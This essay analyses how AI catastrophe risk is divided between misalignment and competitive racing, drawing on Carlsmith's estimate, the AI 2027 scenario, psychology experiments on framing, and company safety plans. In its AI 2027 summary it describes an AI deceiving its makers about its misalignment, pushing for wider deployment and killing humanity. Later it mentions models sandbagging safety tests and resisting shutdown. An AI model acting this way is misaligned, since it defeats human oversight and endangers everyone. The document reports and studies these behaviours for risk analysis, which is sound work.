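The arithmetic is correct. In the example, 3.4 of the 5.1 points depend on both misalignment and competition. Removing either one would eliminate all 3.4, so both shares include them.

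The Shapley value, a method designed for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, can also divide a risk among its causes so that their shares add up to 100%. The method removes the causes one at a time, credits each with the resulting fall in risk, and averages each cause's credits over every possible order of removal.

| Order of removal | Points credited to misalignment | Points credited to competition |
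|---|---|---|
| Competition first, then misalignment | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Misalignment first, then competition | 5.1 | 0 |
| Average | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The method therefore attributes two thirds of the total to misalignment and one third to competition. This is a fair way to divide the total if it has to be divided, but it does not predict what any policy would achieve. An agreement to stop racing would remove 3.4 points, twice the share attributed to competition, if it were reached before anyone had solved alignment, and nothing from this total if it were reached afterward.

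The credit also depends on how finely someone divides the causes. If rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries count as separate causes, and either is enough to create the full pressure, misalignment's credit rises from 3.4 points to 4.0, even though nothing in the world has changed.

The result depends even more on how far the agreement lowers each premise. If it lowered premises 4 and 5 only to 60% and 35%, it would remove about a fifth of the risk instead of two thirds. If it made the original reductions and also lowered premise 3 from 40% to 30%, which would be reasonable given the role of competition there, the total risk would fall to 1.3%. All these versions start from the same 5.1%, so two people can agree on the risk of takeover and on every premise behind it, yet disagree widely about how much of that risk comes from racing.

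### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario of AI development that splits into two endings at a decision about racing. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models and is only months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better than any human at AI research and is working against its makers. Researchers then find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, and the people in charge would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

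In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The US government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI uses the race with China to argue for wider deployment. It oversees the construction of a large robot workforce, then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model. The government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design that lets people read the AI's reasoning and catch misalignment as it develops, and it eventually builds an aligned superintelligence. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, so the Americans make a deal with it.

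Misalignment is already present when the two endings diverge, and the decision to keep racing turns it into extinction. But the endings don't isolate the effect of competition the way the arithmetic does. China keeps racing even in the slowdown ending, and the Americans survive because they solve the technical alignment problem. Slowing down helps mainly by giving researchers the time and authority to solve it.

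*AI 2027* also makes competition one of the causes of the misalignment. Agent-3, the previous system, tries to align Agent-4 but fails, partly because nobody can reliably tell success from failure and partly because decision-makers are not willing enough to give up performance for safety. A researcher who attributed Agent-4's goals entirely to a technical failure would miss the second reason.

The two endings are not evidence of how much a slowdown would help in reality. The authors finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted to depict something more hopeful. Even the slowdown ending is less hopeful than it sounds, because a small committee of company leaders and officials holds power over humanity's future, and things go well largely because the committee decides to share the benefits. The danger of such concentrated power would not appear in a takeover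 estimate like Carlsmith's.

The authors have since revised their dates more than once. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. By early 2026 their timelines had shortened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

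These revisions change when the fork might come but don't show how much depends on it. The later forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. That assumption makes sense for predicting what the technology allows, but it leaves out any deliberate slowdown.

In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what it thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway acceleration, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The plan would spread what might otherwise happen in one year over perhaps a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, as saying the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". So some of the people most closely associated with fear of misaligned takeover recommend an international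 agreement, largely because they think the technical problem needs more time.

### Whether solving alignment would be enough

Naming the risk after misalignment still makes sense because a takeover requires the technical failure. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will not take over, however hard their owners race. Competition does not always lead to catastrophe, as drug companies show, and ending it does not remove the risk. In the invented example, 1.7% of risk is left after the race ends. Doctors similarly define cholera by its bacterium, even though clean water prevents most cases.

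In a footnote, Carlsmith disagreed with Andrew Critch's argument that researchers should focus on interactions among many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "substantially better" about the situation if researchers could reliably align an AI system with the people who designed it.

This defence is weak because "solving" alignment could just mean discovering a method that works, whereas takeover becomes impossible only if every developer of a dangerous system uses that method. Whether they do depends on how much it disadvantages them against their rivals. This was also the central issue in the exchange between Christiano and Critch about the alignment tax.

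Premise 3 reflects this because it compares how hard aligned and misaligned systems are to build. If a new method made aligned systems just as easy to build, the premise would be false, and competition would give nobody a reason to reject the method. If the method worked but took an extra year, aligned systems would still be much harder to build, so the premise could remain true even though researchers had, in one sense, solved the alignment problem.

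Suppose the invented example also includes such a costly method. It would prevent only 30% of takeovers while developers are racing, because most of them would skip it, but 90% if the race ended.

| | Risk with racing | Risk without racing |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| A method that costs nothing extra | 0% | 0% |
| A costly method | 3.6% | 0.2% |

With the costly method, the Shapley calculation attributes about 3.4 points of the risk reduction to ending the race and about 1.5 to the technical discovery, leaving 0.2 points of risk. Competition's share is now more than twice that of the technical problem, whereas before it was half. The only changes are the cost of the solution and its effect on who uses it. The defence is therefore right about cheap solutions but much weaker for expensive ones.

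Racing may also make misalignment harder to solve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that much of safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. Such tests achieve little if nobody can stop the release of a system that fails them. The paper also argues that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with AI systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them.

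Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs powerful AI, both to study and to do the research, so a slowdown would delay that research too. This is a fair objection to a complete halt but a less convincing one to a slower pace, which would still give researchers each new generation of systems and more time to use it. A racing company could compensate for having less time by devoting more of its AI labour to safety, but competition gives it a reason to devote less.

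Even an alignment solution that was easy to adopt and used by everyone would prevent only misaligned takeover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment by itself leaves four other catastrophic risks: domination by whoever controls aligned AI, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting it, the accumulative collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, and gradual disempowerment. They add that some of these risks may be more likely if others are less likely. For example, if misaligned takeover turns out to be unrealistic, deliberate misuse might be more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that states competing for power could cause a catastrophe even with aligned systems.

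Carlsmith's estimate covers only takeover, so these scenarios don't make it wrong, but a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of all the danger from AI. One commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. The commenter suggested giving a broader estimate alongside the narrow one to avoid giving readers a false sense of security.

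### Choosing between technical work and coordination

A takeover estimate of 5.1% sets an upper limit on how much any effort could reduce the risk of takeover, and a funder or government can compare it with the estimates for pandemics or nuclear war. But it doesn't show whether the next million dollars should go to alignment researchers or to diplomats.

Where the money should go depends on the chance of success as well as the size of the reduction in risk. In the original invented example, a cheap solution to alignment would reduce the risk by 5.1 points, and ending the race would reduce it by 3.4. If a million dollars bought a 0.5% chance of the solution or a 1% chance of ending the race, the expected reductions would be about 0.026 and 0.034 points, so the money should go to coordination. If the two chances were equal, it should go to technical work. Neither chance can be worked out from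 the 5.1% estimate.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, later addressed the choice directly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks people should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI development if safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". But he disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to give up technical work and only promote a slowdown. Even if alignment is difficult, he thinks it is well worth trying to make AI systems safe, especially those that could do alignment research themselves.

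He also argues that international coordination may be easier than it looks. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since winning means a lower risk of extinction and a better outcome if humanity survives. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

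Whether the country would accept that extra risk depends on how much it dislikes sharing power. Suppose it values its own victory at 1, extinction at 0 and its rival's victory at r, and values mutual restraint halfway between the two victories. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2. Restraint is better if r is more than about 0.11, so even a country that considered its rival's victory only an eighth as good as its own should hold back, provided it trusted the rival to do the same.

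This works only if both sides believe the extinction risks are real. Carlsmith notes that a government that dismisses the danger might rush whatever its rival does, and might not even want an agreement. Convincing evidence of misalignment from technical research could change its mind, so funding that research may also help diplomacy. An agreement would in turn give researchers more time.

Coordination also creates risks that an estimate of takeover risk leaves out. Carlsmith's main worries are that international limits on AI could concentrate control over it in too few hands, and that badly designed limits could let authoritarian states pull ahead. In the invented example, an agreement that cut takeover risk by 3.4 points but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 4 points would make the future worse, though it would look like a success to someone who considered only takeover risk.

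## Experiments on how categories and stories change probability judgements

Carlsmith's estimate covers a single danger. Dividing the whole risk among several dangers requires a list of categories, and psychologists have found that the choice of list can change people's estimates. If researchers learned to think about AI in terms of accidents and misuse, those categories might account for some of the share of risk they assign to takeover. The experiments make this plausible, but they also show that some framing effects would lower estimates of takeover.

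### Causes left off the list

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how people judge why cars fail to start. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six branches. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

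Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "other", but people moved only part of it.

| Who answered, and which tree | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shorter tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starter, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
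| Mechanics, no starter, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People attributed the rest of the failures to the branches they could see. Students blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full tree, but for 43% when the starter, ignition and mischief branches were missing.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but they still gave "other" less than half of what it should have had. People apparently can know about a cause and still fail to allow for it when a list omits it.

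A similar omission could distort the invented 20% estimate. Suppose that with a full list, a researcher would give 10 points to misaligned takeover, 2 to misuse, 6 to structural pathways and 2 to everything else. Without the structural heading, "everything else" should rise to 8 points. If the researcher moved as much of the missing share there as the mechanics did, "everything else" would get only about 4.5 points, and takeover would rise to about 13. If the researcher moved only as much as the students with the same tree, takeover would get about 14, and misuse and everything else about 3 each. That is close to the original estimate of 15, 3 and 2, even though the researcher's full view gives takeover only half of the risk.

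The example assumes the total stays at 20%, which may be wrong. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A narrow list might therefore make the total too low and takeover's share too high. The results do not show which tree produced more accurate answers, because they compare the groups' answers with each other rather than with repair records.

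### Dividing a heading into parts

Listing causes separately can also raise their total. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by assuming that people attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. People compare the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis, its "support", with the evidence for the alternative:

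judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Separate answers for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

People might take a detailed list as a hint that its items are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

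Adding detail to the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original hypothesis. Suppose someone assigns a support of 6 to the hypothesis of AI takeover and 4 to all other AI catastrophes, so they judge takeover to be 60% likely. If a list of possible wars, oligarchies and collapses raises the support for the other catastrophes to 6, the judged probability of takeover falls to 50%, even if the person already knew everything on the list.

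Later work found the effect less regular than the theory implies. The theory predicts that when people compare only a hypothesis and its opposite, their two estimates will add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) found totals both above and below that. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that naming unusual examples can lower the estimate for a whole category, probably because people then think about its least likely members. A list of far-fetched structural risks could therefore make structural risk look smaller.

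### Starting from an even split

Partition dependence is the tendency of probability judgements to shift with how the possibilities are divided into categories. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people lean towards dividing probability equally among the events a question lists. They suggested that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

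*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication with 603 Americans, tested a subtle version in which only the wording suggests how to divide the possibilities. Half the participants estimated the chance that next Sunday would be hotter than the other days of the week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other half estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which means the same thing but suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. For another question, about a job, participants read part of a recommendation letter and learned that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants.

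| Event | Median answer, yes-or-no wording | Median answer, wording that suggests a longer list | Even split over the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| The applicant gets the job | 70% | 50% | 10% |

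The difference for IBM was not statistically significant. Wording also made little difference when people chose between a certain $10 and $50 if IBM's shares did best: 21% chose the gamble with one wording and 24% with the other. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original 2003 experiments. Partition dependence is therefore real but varies in strength, and it may affect stated probabilities more than decisions.

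*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports that grouping changed how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with strong preferences. The study measured choices rather than forecasts, but AI researchers with firm views may similarly be less influenced by the categories they are given.

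### What even splitting would do to takeover

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an answer as a weighted mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief about the listed events. If that prior belief is an even split, partition dependence would pull a high estimate of takeover down. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports 75% for takeover, 15% for misuse and 10% for structural pathways, and the even split makes up 30% of the answer. The researcher would then put takeover at 62.5%.

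| List of headings | Takeover | Misuse | Structural pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| One heading for each | 62.5% | 20.5% | 17% |
| Structural pathways divided into four headings | 57.5% | 15.5% | 27% |
| Takeover divided into four headings | 72.5% | 15.5% | 12% |

Moving towards an even split lowers the probability given to takeover on every list, because takeover never has as many as three quarters of the headings. A list with only accidents and misuse would also lower it, towards 50%. So partition dependence cannot by itself explain why someone gives takeover 75%, unless takeover has more than 75% of the headings. A critic who thinks the old division inflates takeover has to rely on the effect seen with the fault trees, where people allow too little for whatever the list omits.

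At first glance, respondents to the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers seem to have split probability evenly among its six options. An even split would give each option 16.7%, and the mean answers for the named scenarios were 15% to 18%, though "other" got 25%. Three of the six options were about misaligned AI, and the median total for those three was exactly half.

But means can look like this even when nobody has split their answers evenly. If six people each put 100% on a different option, the mean for every option is also 16.7%. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so at most 4%, or three people, can have divided their answers evenly. For the scenario with a single superintelligence, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter 20% or more. Even splitting makes people's answers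 more alike, so it can't explain this much disagreement.

A weaker pull towards an even split is still possible. If the even split made up 30% of someone's answer, it would add 5 points to each of the six options, so no option could get less than 5%. Since 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, the even split can have made up at most about 30% of those people's answers. At that limit, putting all three misalignment scenarios under one heading would have lowered their total by 7.5 points, for example from 50% to 42.5%. A change of that size could alter a ranking, but it would not make someone who fears takeover mainly fear accidental war instead.

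The survey also gives some reason to doubt that these researchers ignored what the list left out, since "other" had the highest mean of any option. That mean could still be too low. In the fault-tree experiment, students should have given "other" 47% or 61%, depending on the tree, but nobody knows the right figure for AI.

The judgement experiments described here concerned cars, deaths, weather and similar subjects, so they cannot show how strongly framing affects estimates of AI risk. An experiment could measure this by randomly giving some researchers the headings "takeover", "misuse" and "other", and the rest a longer list that also named accidental war and unplanned oligarchy. If researchers with the longer list gave takeover a much lower probability, the headings would matter a great deal, though it would remain unclear which list produced the better estimate. If both groups gave takeover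 about the same probability, that would count against a simple effect of the questionnaire, but it would not rule out a deeper influence of framing, because both groups might already have spent years reading about accidents and misuse.

### Detailed stories

A good story can make an event seem more likely. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together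 and only 0.14% for the suspension alone.

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down. However, the effect does not appear with every story. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, people read about Linda, a fictional former student activist, and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A later replication found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James.

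*AI 2027* describes a takeover almost month by month, and some readers may find that story more likely than a bare statement that AI will take over. Critch's production web and Barak's path from job losses to war are detailed stories about structural dangers, and they also give reasons for each step. Whether stories inflate a researcher's probability of takeover or of structural pathways depends on which ones the researcher has read and found convincing.

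Vividness may more consistently make AI takeover seem more likely. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can imagine or remember it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues found that students and members of the League of Women Voters overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated those that kill one person at a time. They thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, but strokes killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers ran about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

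A takeover by machines is easier to picture than a slow decline in the political value of workers, which could lead people to underestimate gradual disempowerment. The argument is weaker for structural pathways in general, because an accidental nuclear war is also easy to picture. A danger that is easy to imagine can still be real. Slovic and colleagues wrote that availability is often an appropriate guide, since common events are usually easier to remember.

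### Dangers without a number

The form of a danger may also affect whether anyone estimates its probability. A researcher can divide a danger with a clear causal chain into premises, as Carlsmith did with takeover, then give each premise a probability and multiply them. This is harder for gradual disempowerment, in which many small changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another in no fixed order. The claim of quantification bias is that people can then cite a figure for takeover but not for gradual disempowerment, and may come to treat the missing figure as a small one.

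In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly that the most influential approach to existential risk sorts dangers into arbitrary categories and neglects what other fields know about assessing risk. Specialists in natural disasters, for instance, study a society's vulnerability and ability to respond as well as the earthquake or flood itself. A table with one probability per hazard doesn't list weaknesses that make several hazards worse.

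Some of the engineering failures that Slovic and colleagues collected fit this criticism. People recognised mining accidents as a cost of coal power long before they recognised acid rain, whose damage accumulates slowly. But the same collection shows that clear dangers can also go unquantified. Engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. Estimates can also create false confidence. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance that a nuclear reactor core would melt, but official reviewers were certain that it had understated its margins of error.

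Justin, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the focus on misalignment and misuse with a Victorian forecast about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth depended on cheap coal that could not last. He calculated that if consumption kept rising by 3.5% a year, it would reach about 2,600 million tons in 1961, far more than the mines could supply. British production peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, and oil and gas later replaced much of the coal.

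Justin thinks Jevons assumed that people would fall at the "first hurdle" by running out of coal, and so never explored what would happen if they kept burning fossil fuels. Jevons therefore missed climate change and the rise of aggressive oil states. Justin worries that researchers are making a similar mistake when they go straight from observing that AI is becoming more capable than people to concluding that it will take over. Misalignment and misuse are among the first dangers anyone would think of, and myths about genies and gods have prepared people to think of them.

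Jevons's case shows that careful arithmetic about an obvious danger can draw attention away from a larger one. It does not show how often this happens, because Justin chose the example knowing how it turned out. Justin also warns against drawing strong conclusions from past failures of prediction. His other example, the chemist Svante Arrhenius, is a poor example of quantification bias. In 1896 Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 °C. He quantified a very diffuse effect, but misjudged how soon it would come and whether people would welcome it.

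People have also given numerical estimates for diffuse dangers from AI. Critch gave industrial dehumanization 50 percentage points, more than he gave takeover, and the experts in the 2025 Delphi study estimated the danger from concentrated power. Respondents to the 2020 survey did not consider the single-superintelligence scenario much more likely than the others, although it had received far more scrutiny. If detailed analysis strongly inflated estimates, the difference should have been large. The bias may be stronger among people who read the published figures than among the researchers who know how weak those figures are.

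A vague scenario may also deserve a low estimate, depending on why it is vague. "A war made worse by AI" is vague because it covers many different wars, so it must be at least as likely as any one of them. The claim that everyone could lose power to obedient AI is vague because it is missing a step. When Davidson asked how the most powerful people would lose control, the replies did not fully explain it. That gap is a reason for doubt, and a researcher who gives the scenario a low probability because of it is not being biased.

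Dividing a danger into premises does not necessarily raise its estimated probability either. Each premise is either true or false, so an even split would pull its probability towards 50%. A chain of six steps, each 90% likely, has a probability of 53%. If each answer gave 10% weight to the even split, each step would fall to 86% and the chain to 40%. The same pull would have lowered Carlsmith's original estimate only from 5.1% to 4.7%, because some of his premises were above 50% and others below.

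Critics could try to correct a narrow list by adding a heading for every structural risk they can think of. But the added headings would inflate estimates of structural risk in the same way that critics suspect estimates of takeover are inflated. The imaginary researcher's evidence supports 10% for structural pathways, but dividing them into four headings raised the researcher's answer from 17% to 27%. Asking each person to use several lists, including one that divides takeover as finely as the structural pathways, would show how much their answer depends on the headings.

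## What risk lists and company safety plans leave out

People who estimate AI risk probably take many of their categories from published lists and AI companies' safety plans. If those documents listed only accidents and misuse, their readers could easily repeat the fault-tree mistake and underestimate any risks left out.

The two-way division is still in use. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observed that people who sort AI risks by intent often label them either accidents or misuse. But the best-known recent lists include more than these two categories.

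The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two roughly match misuse and accidents, with loss of control counted as a malfunction. The systemic risks are AI's effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. They cover part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe found missing, which was AI's effect on the conditions in which people live. The report mentions the pressure that rivalry puts on developers but does not give it a heading of its own.

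The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel. They did not claim that these problems had become smaller.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside had already gone further in 2023. As Chin summarises it, their overview divides catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. The Uber crash would clearly belong among the organisational risks, even if nobody could prove that competition contributed to it.

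### How often lists mention competition

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 lists and similar documents and sorts them into 24 kinds. The 272 experts in the Delphi study considered the same 24 kinds, so readers can compare how often a danger appears in the lists with how likely the experts thought it was to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures.

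| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Chance of catastrophe, according to the Delphi experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 21.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | about 17% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 18.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 16.6% |

The documents mention misaligned goals more than twice as often as competition, yet the experts gave the two almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe. A danger can therefore be missing from most lists even though specialists don't consider it minor. The study set a low threshold for "catastrophe", so this doesn't show that misaligned goals and competition are equally likely to end in extinction. The repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

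Misuse of some kind appears in 73% of the documents. Governance failure, meaning regulation and oversight that can't keep up with AI, appears in only 27%. Fewer than half of the documents mention governance failure, competition or both.

A broader heading, "socioeconomic and environmental harm", appears in 77%. That isn't strong evidence that the structural critique has succeeded, because the heading also includes the energy use of data centres and the copying of artists' work. One paper counts towards the 77% even though the only kind of risk it covers is environmental harm.

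Under that heading, the documents mention AI's effects on society much more often than the pressures on developers. Inequality and worse jobs appear in 44% of the documents and concentrated power in 41%, about twice the figure for competition. The lists therefore cover the half of the 2019 essay about effects on society better than the half about pressures on developers, which matters more for misaligned takeover.

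These counts have limits because many of the documents are about everyday harms from chatbots rather than catastrophes, and some have a narrow purpose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper about testing AI models, covers only two of the 24 kinds. The repository also can't show how much lists have changed since 2019, because 93% of its documents appeared after 2020.

Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, and the division into accidents and misuse is easier to recognise there. They recorded whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after deployment. About 23% of the risks they could classify involved humans causing harm intentionally, which is close to misuse. Another 20% involved AI systems causing harm unintentionally, which is close to an accident. A further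 8% involved AI systems causing harm intentionally, and a two-way division would count many of these as accidents too.

So accidents and misuse account for roughly half of the risks. The other half may not be structural, because many descriptions left the cause or intention unclear. The scheme also has no category for incentives. If a company cut its safety tests because a rival was about to launch, Slattery and colleagues could record who caused the harm and whether anyone expected it, but not the rival's influence. They acknowledge that the scheme simplifies, and that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour interacting.

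### What the safety plans cover

Company safety plans are narrower than the risk lists. The table compares the approach that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin describes it. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

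| Plan or code | Dangers it deals with |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misuse and misalignment |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields |
| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation |

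Shah and colleagues began with four areas: the two in the table, mistakes, and structural risks. A mistake is harm that the AI system did not know it would cause, such as a power cut after a system overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI system intends, and their causes last long enough that there is "in principle" plenty of time to counteract them. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 essay.

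Shah and colleagues give another definition in the same paper, under which a misaligned takeover can count as structural if a rival's system would have taken over anyway. The definition above rules this out because the AI system intended the takeover.

The condition about time is meant to separate structural risks from mistakes, which result from a short sequence of outputs. It fits gradual disempowerment well but war less well. Before 1914 the European powers had years to change their railway timetables, but only weeks once the crisis began. Time also helps only if people can use it. The firms in Critch's production web have plenty of warning, but none can afford to stop alone.

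Shah and colleagues then set aside both mistakes and structural risks, for different reasons. They thought severe harm was much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes. They called structural risks "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. A developer has little power over these risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, and deciding what counts as a solution may require a political debate. Technical work might still help. For example, if developers could reliably train AI to pursue any chosen aim, governments could regulate AI even when the aim was hard to define precisely.

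The paper's examples of structural risks include a gradual loss of human control, lasting dictatorship, and AI companions that distract people from real relationships. Racing between developers is not among them, although the paper warns elsewhere about a "race to the bottom on safety". Like the repository, the paper lists AI's effects on society more fully than the pressures on its developers.

OpenAI lists the conditions a danger must meet to be tracked closely. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of a model's capabilities must be able to measure the danger. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

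Most structural pathways would fail at least one of these conditions. A nuclear war that began because both sides feared for their submarines would be severe enough, but testing a single model could not show how close it was. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably build up over years, and governments could remedy some of the damage with taxes and payments. Gradual disempowerment might eventually become impossible to remedy, but it would depend on how far institutions relied on AI, which capability tests do not measure.

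OpenAI also has five "research categories", some of them for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously, so difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain why structural risks are left out. All five categories cover things a model might be able to do, such as deliberately doing badly in safety tests, or copying itself and resisting shutdown. Because the framework is organised around a model's abilities, it has no place for a danger that arises from how companies or states treat one another.

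Anthropic comes closer to naming a structural risk, because its threshold for automated research refers to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now the company tests only for automation of AI research. The threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The planned precautions include better protection against theft, detailed records of AI development, and checks for misaligned behaviour. These would not reassure a rival state that feared being left behind, and that state might attack even if they all worked.

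The EU code calls the four dangers in the table "systemic risks", but they have little in common with the systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues would put weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A reader who sees "systemic" in both documents could easily think the code covers unemployment or lost autonomy.

### A narrow view or a division of labour

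These omissions may reflect a narrow view of the danger, or a decision to leave other risks to people better placed to deal with them. The companies' own statements mostly support the second explanation. Dafoe and his colleagues define structural risks and explain why a developer can't solve them alone, so they can hardly have overlooked them. Anthropic writes that the total risk depends on several developers. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

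Companies also deal with some dangers outside their main safety plans. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, but it still limits the use of its tools in political campaigns and investigates misuse. Anthropic says its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society address concerns beyond catastrophic risk.

The division of labour makes sense for unemployment, since a company can't rewrite the tax system. It makes less sense for racing, because each company decides its own pace. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that a company can slow down at least a little. Companies also have a commercial motive to leave their pace out of a safety plan, because including it could commit them to giving up a lead. The omission may therefore partly reflect self-interest, rather than a narrow view or a sensible allocation of tasks.

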